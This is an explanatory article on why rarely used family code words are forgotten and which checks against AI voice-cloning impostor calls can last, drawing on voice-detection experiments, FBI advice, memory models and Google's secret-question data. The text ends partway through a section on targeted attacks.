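# Why rarely used verification secrets are forgotten, and which checks against AI impersonation can last for years

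## Why a familiar voice no longer identifies a caller

A verification secret is something two people share so that one can prove their identity to the other, usually by saying it. Relatives most often use a code word, also called a safe word or safe phrase, which they agree on in advance and keep to themselves. Families used code words before the current worry about AI. Allison Parshall, one of the editors who contributed to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, has had a family code word since elementary school. It was meant to stop a stranger from collecting her by claiming that her parents had sent him, and she doesn't think the family ever had to use it.

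People who agree on a code word usually go years without needing it. The recent interest in code words comes from voice cloning, which uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording. Police forces and banks now recommend a code word as a defence against cloned voices, so many families may come to depend on a word that nobody has said aloud since they chose it.

### What cloning needs and what it produces

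To clone a voice, a user gives a commercial service a recording of the speaker. The software converts the recording into a numerical representation of the voice, which it applies to typed text or to another person's speech. McAfee, a security company, needed only three seconds of audio to get what it called an 85% match, according to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). The 85% is a similarity score, not the share of listeners who were fooled. Consumer Reports assessed six cloning products in March 2025 and found that four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio after ticking a box to say they had the right to.

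Video no longer identifies a caller either. In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker had at first suspected phishing, but dropped the suspicion because the people on the call looked and sounded right.

### Whether listeners can tell

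Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran the most useful experiment for judging a phone call, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, and recruited 604 listeners in two groups. One group of 304 heard pairs of clips, mostly a few seconds long, and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial, so they were in roughly the same position as someone answering the phone.

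When both clips came from the same real person, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median was 83% when one clip was a clone of the other speaker, and 11% when the clips came from two different people whom the researchers had used software to pair for similar voices. These medians give a rough estimate of how strongly recognising a voice counts as evidence. The judgement "that's her" favours the real person over a human soundalike by about 100 to 11, a factor of nine, but over a clone by only 100 to 83, a factor of 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

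The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and labeled it real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to classify. Every listener correctly classified six of the recordings, all of them real, which contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um" and "ah". Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, though their follow-up test of the idea had only 30 participants and did not separate the effects of length and spontaneity.

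Listeners do even worse when the recordings are clean. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned voices from about four minutes of speech per person, removed breaths and noise from the real and cloned recordings, and played 40 of each to 50 listeners. The listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Psychologists measure this ability with a sensitivity score, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices called human, F is the share of fakes called human, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means listeners cannot tell the two apart. The average here was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment with 50 new listeners gave 0.13, just distinguishable from zero but too low to be of practical use.

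Some studies are less bleak. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people distinguished real from artificial voices significantly better than chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier studies, many of which put accuracy between 60% and 80%. The cloning system alone can shift average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. But even 80% accuracy is poor protection for someone deciding whether to wire money, and the listeners in these studies usually knew that some voices might be fake.

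Most of this work also used strangers' voices. There is little evidence on whether people do better with voices they know, and it is not encouraging. Gohsen and colleagues describe an online study by Barnekow and others that cloned the voice of a university professor known to the 102 participants. They correctly identified the clone in 37% of cases. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this figure should not be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but knowing the professor plainly did not make them reliable. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that familiarity may even make people easier to deceive, because a voice that resembles someone we know makes us less wary.

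Training has not helped much either. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that teaching people which cues to listen for brings modest gains. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at detecting it. None of these studies tested the call families fear, a late-night phone call in the voice of a crying relative. Gohsen's team found no general loss of accuracy when it distracted its 30 listeners with a light memory task, but that kind of distraction is very different from panic.

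### Official advice and reported losses

In December 2024, the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advised the public to create a secret word or phrase with their families, to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, and to hang up on callers who claim to represent a bank or organisation and ring it directly. A year later, the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) repeated the code-word advice for cases in which criminals send doctored photographs of a supposed hostage, and added that people should always try to reach the loved one before considering a ransom. In July 2026, an FBI notice about criminals who pose as its own staff still recommended listening closely, but conceded in the same sentence that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". The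 experimental evidence supports that concession more than it supports the advice to listen closely.

Neither of the notices that recommend a code word mentions how to remember it. Navy Federal, an American credit union, assumes relatives will remember the word, telling customers that real family members will know it and scammers won't. *Safe Phrases*, from the British bank Starling, takes forgetting more seriously. It recommends a short phrase, a mnemonic and, if needed, a copy on paper. But it also recommends changing the phrase "every now and again", and people may then confuse the old phrase with the new one. Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the listening experiment, has a code word with his wife. He told Scientific American that couples should quiz each other occasionally, because a word used so seldom "is easy to forget".

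The amount of money lost to cloned voices is hard to estimate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the total would include an investment fraud that advertised a nonexistent AI trading program but omit a mother who never suspected that the voice she heard was artificial. Investment scams accounted for about 70% of the $893 million. Fraud against businesses by people posing as executives or suppliers accounted for about $30 million. "Distress" scams, in which a relative's cloned voice begs for help, accounted for just over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI-related total.

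The crime that family code words are meant to stop is small according to the official figures. The true figure is surely higher, since the official ones count only victims who recognised the cloning and reported the crime, but nobody knows by how much. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that all scams together cost American adults $68 billion in 2025 and that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Starling Bank quotes a poll in which 28% of Britons believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them within a year, but says on the same page that its own customers have not reported the problem. A family may therefore never need its code word, or may need it once, long after agreeing on it.

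### Four kinds of check, and some terms

A person who doubts a caller can ask for something the caller should remember, such as a code word or the answer to a private question, or something the caller should have, such as a number on their phone that changes every 30 seconds. They can also switch to another channel, most simply by hanging up and calling the person on a number already known to be theirs. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification, which *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) defines as confirming a request through a separate, independent means of communication. Or they can involve someone else. NASA Federal's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* suggests calling another relative who can say whether the story is true.

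*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026), given to a Senate committee, describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who in February 2020 nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for a caller posing as his son. He stopped only because his real son happened to call.

Suppose Ruth and her grown-up son Daniel agree on "heron" as their secret word, and later someone calls Ruth in Daniel's voice and asks for money. Ruth, who demands proof of identity, is the asker, and the caller, who must provide it, is the answerer. If Ruth asks "What's our word?", the caller needs recall, which means producing a remembered item without help. If she asks "Is it heron, otter or badger?", the caller needs only recognition, which means picking out the item when it is presented. Recognition is usually easier, but here it would also give an impostor a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The retention interval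 is the time between the last use of a secret and the moment someone needs it. If Ruth and Daniel last used "heron" at Christmas 2023 and the call comes at Christmas 2026, the retention interval is three years.

Ruth makes a false rejection when she hangs up on the real Daniel because he said "kingfisher", and a false acceptance when she sends money to a stranger who said "heron". Being more lenient makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. If she accepts "some sort of bird", she will turn her son away less often but will be easier to rob.

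Fallback authentication is a second way of proving identity when someone has lost or forgotten the normal one. For example, Starling advises people to end the call if the caller can't give the phrase, then make contact on another platform and ask for it there. A son who has forgotten the phrase on the telephone will also have forgotten it on WhatsApp, so almost all the protection comes from changing the channel rather than repeating the question.

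### Four conditions for a check that lasts

A check that has to work after years without use must meet four conditions:

- The answerer can still give the proof.
- Outsiders still cannot.
- The asker still asks.
- A failed check leads to a second route that is no easier to cheat.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. For example, three years after Ruth and Daniel agreed on "heron", Ruth gets a call from an unfamiliar number at eleven at night. A voice that sounds unmistakably like Daniel's says he has been in a car accident abroad and needs £2,000 for the hospital.

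The caller may really be Daniel, on a borrowed phone in a hospital corridor. When Ruth asks for their code word, he remembers only that it was an animal and that they chose it in the kitchen. She hangs up, as the advice says she should. If it was Daniel, she has prevented no theft and has cut him off from the only number he knows by heart.

The caller could also be a criminal who has cloned a relative's voice and learned the family's secret word. Getting the word takes no great skill. Tanya Lewis, another of the editors in the Scientific American article, proposed a secret question to her family, and one of them promptly typed the answer into the group chat. The family then replaced it. If Ruth's family had left "heron" in a chat, a criminal who later broke into one of their accounts would give the right word at once, and Ruth would be more certain that the caller was genuine than if she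 had never asked.

In another version, the word is still secret and Ruth and her son both know it, but she never asks for it because she is frightened and the voice sounds like his. Jennifer DeStefano, whom criminals had convinced with an imitation of her 15-year-old daughter, asked a Senate subcommittee how often anyone has stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity. She answered, "more than likely, never." Criminals may also stop the victim from asking. The man who called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, played what sounded like the daughter crying for help, then cut the voice off and ordered Del Mastro not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400.

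Last, suppose Ruth does ask for the code word, and the criminal doesn't know it. He says, "Mum, I hit my head, I can't think. Ask me something else." She asks the name of their first dog, which appears under a photograph on Daniel's Instagram page. The code word was secret, Daniel would have known it, and Ruth asked for it, but she then let the impostor through by accepting an easier question. Ordinary forgetting makes this trick more believable, because the more often real sons forget the word, the less strange it sounds when a caller says he has.

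## Passwords used every day or every eight days: how disuse leads to forgetting

A real son's chance of forgetting the family's word should depend on how long it has gone unused. Ordinary passwords show the effect on a small scale, because people type them at known times and a computer records whether they succeed. One of the 27 people Stobert and Biddle (2014) interviewed for *The Password Life Cycle* used to write down her work password before a two-week vacation, because otherwise she would forget it by the time she returned. She stopped when she began taking only a week at a time, since she said she could remember it for that long.

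Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting of Passwords*, measured the same thing by controlling how often people logged in.

### A month of eight passwords

The experiment ran for about a month per person. It began with 109 people, recruited mainly around a university, and the analysis covers the 100 who completed enough of the tasks. Most were students, and the mean age was 24. Each created passwords for eight mock accounts, including a bank, an email service and a coupon site, adding one new account a day. They were then asked to log in to one account every day, another every two days, and so on up to every eight days, with the intervals randomly assigned to accounts. The site stopped browsers from filling in passwords and rejected any password too similar to the participant's others. In the exit survey, nobody reported writing a password down.

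A login counted as a failure only after five wrong attempts, at which point the participant received a link to choose a new password. These are the success rates over 9,241 logins, with the odds they correspond to:

| Days between logins | Successful logins | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 29.3 |
| 2 | 94.2% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 87.1% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 87.1% | 6.8 |
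| 6 | 83.3% | 5.0 |
| 7 | 81.3% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 4.1 |

The last column gives the recall odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Odds show the pattern better than percentages because they roughly halve each time the interval doubles. Gao and colleagues found that the best-fitting curve was odds = 29.97 × f^−0.98, where f is the number of days between logins.

The longer gap is only part of the reason, because an account with a daily login also got about eight times as much practice as one with a login every eight days. Gao's team grouped the logins by how many times the person had already used that password, and the fitted success rate was about 63% for the first login, 89% for the second and 95% for the third. Some of that rise is due to selection. People who forgot a password replaced it and started again at login one, so the later logins came from passwords that people had already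 remembered. Replacement was common, with participants using 1,443 passwords for 800 accounts.

The 63% success rate is the closest match to the situation of a family that chose a word and never tried it out. These people failed more than a third of the time, even though they had invented the password themselves no more than eight days before this first use and were allowed five attempts.

Passwords that cracking software could break were easier to recall than those it could not, so if a family picks an obvious word to help the answerer remember it, an impostor can also guess it more easily.

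### Why past use predicts recall

The experiment tested a theory that goes back to Anderson and Schooler's 1991 paper *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*. In the New York Times, what parents say to children, and email, they found that the chance of an item turning up again depends on how often, how recently and in what pattern it has turned up before. A politician who was in the headlines ten times this month is more likely to be there tomorrow than one who appeared once last year. People's ability to remember an item depends on the same things in the same way. They argued that this is because human memory is adapted to make available whatever is likely to be needed.

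Forgetting information we don't use is sensible for most purposes, but a code word is an exception. Someone may go three years without using "heron" and then need it one night without warning.

Gao's team found little evidence that importance makes up for rare use, although the version of the theory they started from predicts that it should. Participants rated banking and email as the most important kinds of account, yet the recall odds were slightly lower for financial accounts (10.4) and for email and social networks (9.1) than for news and music (13.9) or coupons and daily deals (12.2). The differences were small, and the accounts were mock ones with no money in them, so this is weak evidence about a word that guards against real theft. Still, a family shouldn't count on remembering a word just because it matters.

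To turn the theory into numbers, Gao and colleagues used ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that psychologists have fitted to many memory experiments. It measures how accessible a memory is by its activation. The part of activation that comes from past use is

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

The sum has one term for each of the n times the person has used the item, where t₁ is the time since the first use, t₂ is the time since the second, and so on. The exponent d is the rate of decay, which is often near 0.5 and was 0.42 for these passwords, and ln is the natural logarithm. With d = 0.5, each term is one divided by the square root of t. The amount a single use adds to the sum therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly, from 1 after one day to 0.5 after four days and 0.1 after a hundred days.

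Cues in the situation can raise activation further. Participants who had worked the account into the password, such as "shoptillyoudrop!" for a shopping site, succeeded 94% of the time, against 91% for the others. If A is the total activation, from past use and cues together, the recall odds are

odds = e^((A − τ)/s)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and τ (tau) is a threshold. When A equals τ, the odds are 1, which means an even chance of remembering. The symbol s stands for noise, the random variation in activation from one moment to the next. Recall declines gradually if s is large, but if s is small it drops abruptly from nearly certain to nearly impossible as activation falls below the threshold.

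For someone who logs in every f days, the past uses lie f, 2f, 3f and so on up to nf days back. Putting those times into the sum and approximating it with an integral gives

odds ≈ k × f^(−d/s) × n^((1−d)/s)

where k is a constant. With the fitted values, d = 0.4213 and s = 0.4113, doubling the gap between logins halves the odds, while doubling the number of past logins multiplies them by about 2.7.

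### A code word after two years

Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on "heron" on day 0 and the alarming phone call comes on day 730. If neither of them uses the word in between, the sum has a single term. With d = 0.5 and time measured in days, that term is 730^−0.5, or about 0.037.

Now suppose that Ruth quizzed Daniel on days 1, 7, 30, 180 and 365. By day 730 those rehearsals are 729, 723, 700, 550 and 365 days old. Together with the original agreement they give

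0.037 + 0.037 + 0.037 + 0.038 + 0.043 + 0.052 = 0.244

The sum is 6.6 times as large, and the formula raises that ratio to the power 1/s. With Gao's value of s, the five rehearsals therefore multiply the odds of recall by about 98. If Daniel had a 1% chance of remembering the unrehearsed word, rehearsal raises it to 50%. A 10% chance becomes 92%, and a 50% chance becomes 99%.

We can't tell which of these starting points is right, because that depends on τ, which nobody has estimated for family code words. The multiplier is uncertain too. In an experiment on foreign vocabulary, described below, s was 0.25, which would raise the factor from 98 to about 1,800. For any plausible s, though, a few rehearsals improve the odds a great deal, which is good support for Hany Farid's advice that couples quiz each other occasionally.

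### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula takes account only of how old each use is, so it leaves out the benefit of spacing rehearsals apart, which is among the most reliable findings in the study of memory. If Ruth and Daniel had said "heron" six times in the kitchen on the first evening and never again, the sum on day 730 would be 0.222, almost as high as after a year of rehearsals. If they had crammed all five rehearsals into day 365, it would be 0.299, which is higher.

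Pavlik and Anderson tried to fix this in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*. They had 40 people learn the English meanings of Japanese words, with 2, 14 or 98 other trials between practices of the same word. People did worse on the widely spaced words during the first session, but better on them when they returned a day or a week later. This advantage was larger for words they had practised more often.

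The corrected model lets each use of an item decay at its own rate, d = c × e^m + a, where m is the activation at the moment of that use and c and a are constants. Repeating a word while it is still fresh therefore adds a term that fades faster than one added when the word is hard to retrieve. By day 730, the sixth "heron" of the evening contributes very little, and a rehearsal after six months contributes much more. In their fuller account, *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, Pavlik and Anderson (2005) report that the relative benefit of spacing grew with longer retention intervals. Their intervals were short compared with those a family would need, but the trend favours the spread-out schedule, and the 0.244 probably understates its lead over cramming.

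### The forgetting curve

The idea that a memory fades quickly at first and then more slowly is much older than ACT-R. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, spent months around 1880 memorising rows of nonsense syllables and relearning them after intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days. He called his measure savings. If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, the savings were 5 out of 25, or 20%.

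Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one of themselves as the only subject. Joeri Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of 104 syllables. The results stand here beside those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication:

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
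|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

All four people forgot far more in the first day than in the following thirty. This is a reason for a family to try out its word soon after choosing it, while everyone still thinks of it as new.

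The percentages themselves don't apply to "heron", which should be remembered longer than a row of 13 nonsense syllables because it means something. Savings also measure how quickly someone relearns a thing with the answer in front of him, while Daniel has to recall the word on the phone without seeing it. He might relearn "heron" faster than he would learn a new word and still be unable to recall it when Ruth asks.

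Dros's low figure at 31 days is hard to explain. He had learned all the lists for that interval close together near the start, which may have weakened his memory of them. He also took longer to learn new lists as the experiment went on, by an average of 2.67 seconds per day. Correcting for that raises the 4.1% to 13.7%, still below the other three. The slowing could be due to fatigue or to interference from the lists he had already learned.

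### Fading and confusion

Psychologists have two main explanations of forgetting. One is decay, in which a memory weakens over time if it isn't used. The other is interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because the longer a memory goes unused, the more similar things the person learns. Murre and Dros tried to tell them apart in their data and couldn't.

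Decay is the obvious worry for most families, but a family that has changed its word also has to consider interference from the old one. Suppose Ruth and Daniel rehearsed "heron" on the schedule above until somebody typed it into the group chat. On day 400 they replaced it with "lantern", which they never rehearsed. On day 730, "lantern" is 330 days old and has a sum of 0.055, while "heron" still has a sum of 0.244, more than four times as much. If Daniel is tired or frightened, the old word may well come to him first.

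If Ruth turns him away, she may be rejecting her son. If she accepts "heron" because it used to be right, she is accepting a word they dropped because outsiders might know it. She may also have forgotten which word is current, and could then reject "lantern" from the real Daniel.

Changing the phrase "every now and again", as Starling Bank suggests, loses the benefit of practising the old phrase, which can then interfere with recall of the new one. After a leak, the family has to change the phrase and should rehearse the new one at least as often as it rehearsed the old. If there has been no leak and nobody has spoken the phrase to an outsider, a routine change seems to have little benefit.

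Studies of picture passwords suggest that the effect can be large. In 2009 Everitt and colleagues found that people who used four passwords made up of faces each week failed to log in about ten times as often as those who used one such password once a week.

The password experiment by Gao and colleagues can't show how much of the forgetting was due to interference, because every participant had eight new passwords and there was no group with only one. People who had at least 13 online accounts in their daily lives succeeded more often (93%) than people who had fewer (89%), which is evidence against the idea that each additional password makes all the others harder to remember. The people with more accounts may just have had more practice at inventing passwords they could remember.

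### From one month to several years

A gap of two years is about 91 times as long as the longest gap in the password experiment, and predictions for gaps beyond that range depend heavily on the choice of curve. In addition to the power curve given earlier, Gao's team fitted an exponential one, odds = 27.45 × e^(−0.27f), which matched the data less well, but not absurdly so. At eight days the two curves give success rates of 80% and 76%. At thirty days the power curve gives 52% and the exponential less than 1%. At two years the power curve gives between 4% and 5%, but there is no good reason to trust that estimate either.

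Ebbinghaus's data also fit formulas that give very different long-term predictions. His own logarithmic formula and a sum of two exponentials both account for more than 99% of the variation in his savings, the share of the original learning time saved when relearning. Extended to two years, the logarithmic formula predicts savings of about 16%, while the sum of exponentials predicts practically none.

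A few people have been tested after a gap about this long. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, had participants memorise eight facts, each pairing a sport with two times in the week (such as skydiving with Saturday at five and Monday at four), and then practise filling in the missing days or hours over four sessions. About 380 days later, 11 of the participants returned. The error rate rose from 2.1% in the fourth session to 14.2% in the session after the gap, then fell to 1.7% in the next one.

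This result is encouraging, but a family would be wrong to expect the same. The participants had practiced each fact about 160 times before the gap. They answered by clicking on days and hours in a list, which is easier than recalling a word without prompts. The 14.2% is also an average over a whole session of fresh practice, and performance was worst at the start, when it matters most for a caller who needs the code word and can't warm up first.

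The study also found that the activation formula fits such long gaps only if time between sessions counts for less than time within them. In the year-long data, with the decay parameter d held at 0.5, a day away from the task aged a memory by about as much as 13 rounds of practice, and a single session contained 40 rounds. Pavlik and Anderson needed a similar correction and multiplied the time between their sessions by 0.031, so that 23 hours counted as about 43 minutes. One possible reason is that doing similar things afterwards weakens a memory, and time matters only because a person does more of them as it passes.

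The ratio of 6.6 in the worked example does not change under this correction. Every gap in the example runs to hundreds of days, so the correction shrinks every age by the same factor. Only the absolute level of recall changes, and that was already unknown.

The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Gao's were mostly students in their twenties, whereas many of the people who will have to give or check a code word are old enough to be their parents or grandparents. The participants also had a familiar login page in front of them and five tries. But they had to reproduce eight exact strings of characters, while a family needs one ordinary word. Some of these differences made remembering easier and others made it harder, so their net effect can't be determined.

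A month of logins is enough to establish that recall falls as use becomes rarer, and that much of the memorization happens during the first few successful attempts. But measuring the recall rate in the second or third year requires letting people go months or years without using a secret and then asking them for it.

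## Google's secret questions: answers forgotten, changed and invented

Secret questions were for years a common form of fallback authentication, and they work much like a family's question about its first dog. When someone opened an account, the website asked a personal question, such as the name of a first pet, and stored the answer. It didn't ask again until the person lost the password, often months or years later. Websites thus tested, without meaning to, whether millions of people could remember a rarely used answer.

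In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Bonneau, Caron and colleagues analysed the first large collection of real answers to secret questions, which came from Google. They used hundreds of millions of stored answers to work out how easily a stranger could guess them. According to their presentation slides, they used about 11 million account recovery attempts from 2013 to find out how often people got their own answers right.

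### How often people could answer

*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), a summary on the computer-science blog The Morning Paper, reports that 61% of English-speaking users in the United States answered their secret questions correctly when they needed to, compared with 44% of French-speaking users in France. The reason for the gap is unclear.

People who instead asked for a code by text message got back into their accounts 81% of the time, and those who used email did so 75% of the time. Neither method relies on memory, since the user only has to read a code and type it in. Both can still fail after long disuse, because people change their phone numbers and lose email addresses when they leave a job.

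How often users recalled their answers depended heavily on the question. They recalled city of birth most often, 80.1% of the time, according to The Register's *City of birth?* (2015). *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), Google's public account of the study, reports success rates for Americans of 76% for a father's middle name, 55% for a first phone number, 22% for a library card number and 9% for a frequent flyer number.

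Success rates also fell with time, mostly in the first three months. PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break* reports that people who had named their favourite food gave the same answer 74% of the time after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. The odds of success were therefore 2.8 to 1 after a month, 1.1 to 1 after three months and 0.9 to 1 after a year. If the odds had halved with each doubling of the interval after three months, as they did for the passwords that Gao and colleagues tested, only about 22% of people would have succeeded after a year.

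The decline is probably slower because people don't have to remember what they typed. Someone who still likes pizza best can work out the answer again, whereas nothing Daniel knows about himself would lead him to "heron". The comparison is rough because the Google figures come from whoever was recovering an account at each point, and people who lose a password after a month may differ from those who lose one after a year.

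### Personal questions against invented phrases

Google's records can't show how a personal question compares with a word or phrase that a family makes up. An older experiment can. Zviran and Haga (1990), in *A Comparison of Password Techniques for Multilevel Authentication Mechanisms*, gave 103 graduate students a questionnaire that asked them to invent a password and a passphrase, memorise a password the researchers had assigned, answer 20 personal questions and write down 20 pairs of associated words. The instructions told them to memorise the secrets without writing them down. Three months later all 103 tried to produce everything again:

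| Type of secret | Correct after three months |
|---|---|
| Personal facts (6 questions) | 84% |
| Personal opinions (14 questions) | 70% |
| Second word of a pair, given the first | 69% |
| Both words of a pair, given nothing | 21% |
| Assigned password, pronounceable | 38% |
| Password the student invented | 27% |
| Passphrase the student invented | 21% |
| Assigned password, random characters | 13% |

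Even these figures overstate how much the students remembered. All seven who produced their random password had written it down, so no student had remembered one.

The passphrase result is the most worrying for families, because banks such as Starling recommend a short phrase. The students chose their own phrases, which averaged five words, yet almost four in five students could not recall theirs after three months without practice. A family might do better because it has only one secret to learn and more reason to care about it, whereas the students had to memorise several at one sitting and had nothing to lose by forgetting them.

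Personal questions did much better partly because the question is a cue. On average, the students recalled only 4.1 of their 20 word pairs without help, but supplied 13.8 of the second words when they saw the first ones. "What's our word?" gives Daniel almost no cue. Ruth could instead agree with him that when she says "umbrella" he replies "heron". She would have to keep a note of the prompt, but a burglar who found the note would learn little from it.

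The students also misjudged their own memories. At the end of the second session, they ranked invented passwords as the easiest kind to remember, though most of them had just failed to recall theirs. Personal questions came third, behind the word pairs. A relative who feels sure of remembering the family's phrase may also be wrong.

### Why an answer goes wrong

People can fail a secret question without having forgotten the answer. About a fifth of Google's users failed the question about their city of birth, though hardly any of them can have forgotten it. In Zviran and Haga's experiment, 7% of the students gave a mother's maiden name that didn't match their earlier answer, although few adults forget that either.

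Some of these failures must come from wording. *Love and Authentication* (Jakobsson, Stolterman and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a user who can't remember whether he entered his birthplace as "Brooklyn", "New York City" or "NYC". All three are true, but the computer accepts only one. A human questioner can avoid most of this trouble. If Ruth asks Daniel where he was born and he names the district instead of the city, she knows he is right.

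In other cases the answer has changed. Zviran and Haga's students repeated their earlier answer only 50% of the time for a favourite restaurant and 58% for a favourite actor, compared with 93% for the maiden name. Zviran and Haga suggest that some students had changed their minds, while others had hesitated between two answers the first time and later chose the other one. Other preferences were steadier, with 87% for a favourite flower and 86% for a favourite type of music.

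Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* attributes the decline in the favourite-food figures to changing answers. That is plausible, but the figures alone can't distinguish users whose favourite food changed from those who forgot which food they had given as their answer.

Ordinary forgetting is easiest to see in the questions about numbers. A frequent flyer number is unconnected to anything else a person knows, and most people read it off a card when they need it. Only 9% of Google's American users could give theirs. Here, too, some of those who failed may never have entered a real number.

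### Lies that their authors forget

Many people deliberately gave false answers to Google's questions. In a survey by Bonneau's team, 37% of those who admitted doing so said they had wanted to make their answers harder to guess. The paper's abstract reports the figure this way, but Google's blog post describes it as a share of people in general. According to PLANADVISER, the survey had 1,500 respondents, and 15% gave false answers to make them easier to remember.

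The lies had the opposite of both intended effects. People who made up an answer were worse at recalling it later. A user who lied has to remember both that they lied and what they said, and the question keeps reminding them of the true answer. The team could also detect some false answers by their length. An American phone number has seven or ten digits, or a few more characters if the user types hyphens, so an answer of any other length is probably not a phone number.

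False answers were also easier to guess, because people tend to invent the same ones. An attacker who tried only the most common answer to the frequent flyer number question could get into 4.2% of the English-speaking accounts that used it. If everyone had answered truthfully, a single guess should almost never have succeeded, because genuine frequent flyer numbers are all different.

### The trade-off between memorable and guessable

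An attacker who knows nothing about a person can still guess the most popular answer. Bursztein and Caron report that "pizza" was the right answer to the favourite-food question for 19.7% of English-speaking users. In ten tries, an attacker would guess a Spanish speaker's father's middle name 21% of the time, an Arabic speaker's first teacher 24% of the time, and a Korean speaker's city of birth 39% of the time.

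An attacker can learn which answers are popular without Google's records. For questions about names, Bonneau's team collected 100 million names from a public Facebook directory. For the other questions, they paid 1,000 people online to answer them, which took less than a day and cost $100. For the easy questions, these lists worked almost as well as lists made from Google's records.

These numbers can be put together in the same way as those for recognising a voice, by dividing how often the real person gives the right answer by how often an impostor does:

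| Question | Real user correct | Stranger correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent flyer number | 9% | 4.2% (one guess) | 2 |
| Favourite food, after a year | 47% | 19.7% (one guess) | 2.4 |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% (ten guesses) | 5 |
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% (ten guesses) | 11 |
| City of birth and father's middle name | 59% | 1% (ten guesses) | 59 |

The ratios are approximate, and the last three would be higher if the stranger had only one guess. Against a blind guesser, even the worst of these questions is better evidence than the sound of a cloned voice, which had a ratio of 1.2. The frequent flyer number, which ought to be the most secure, has the lowest ratio in the table because few real users know theirs and many of the others have made one up.

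Asking two questions raises the ratio greatly, but 41% of the real users would then fail. Google never asked two questions together, so Bursztein and Caron calculated the combined figures from the separate ones. Their results match simple multiplication (0.79 × 0.74 is about 0.58, and 0.069 × 0.146 is about 0.01), which assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the other. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger guessing blindly. But an impostor who has found the family's tree on a genealogy site may have both answers, in which case the second question adds no protection and still turns away real relatives.

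Jakobsson and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by asking many easy questions and forgiving some mistakes. Users marked whether they really liked, really disliked or didn't care about things such as country music and game shows. When they returned one or two weeks later, repeating a strong opinion raised their score, moving from "like" to "don't care" left it unchanged, and reversing from "like" to "dislike" lowered it sharply. Real users' tastes change a little but seldom reverse, whereas an impostor often picks the opposite answer. With the best settings, the system rejected none of the real users and accepted 3.8% of simulated strangers and 10.5% of friends.

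That is far better than any single question, but the test was short and its main result came from only 26 people. The researchers also picked the passing score that best suited their data. Reaching such low error rates took about 24 questions, which is too many for a frightened mother on the phone.

### Guesses by people who know the answerer

The Google figures describe attacks in which the criminal will settle for any account he can break into. *What's in a Name?*, a study of questions about names, calls this a trawling attack. In a targeted attack, he wants one person's account and can research that person first. Anyone who has cloned Daniel's voice and found his mother's number has already begun a targeted attack.

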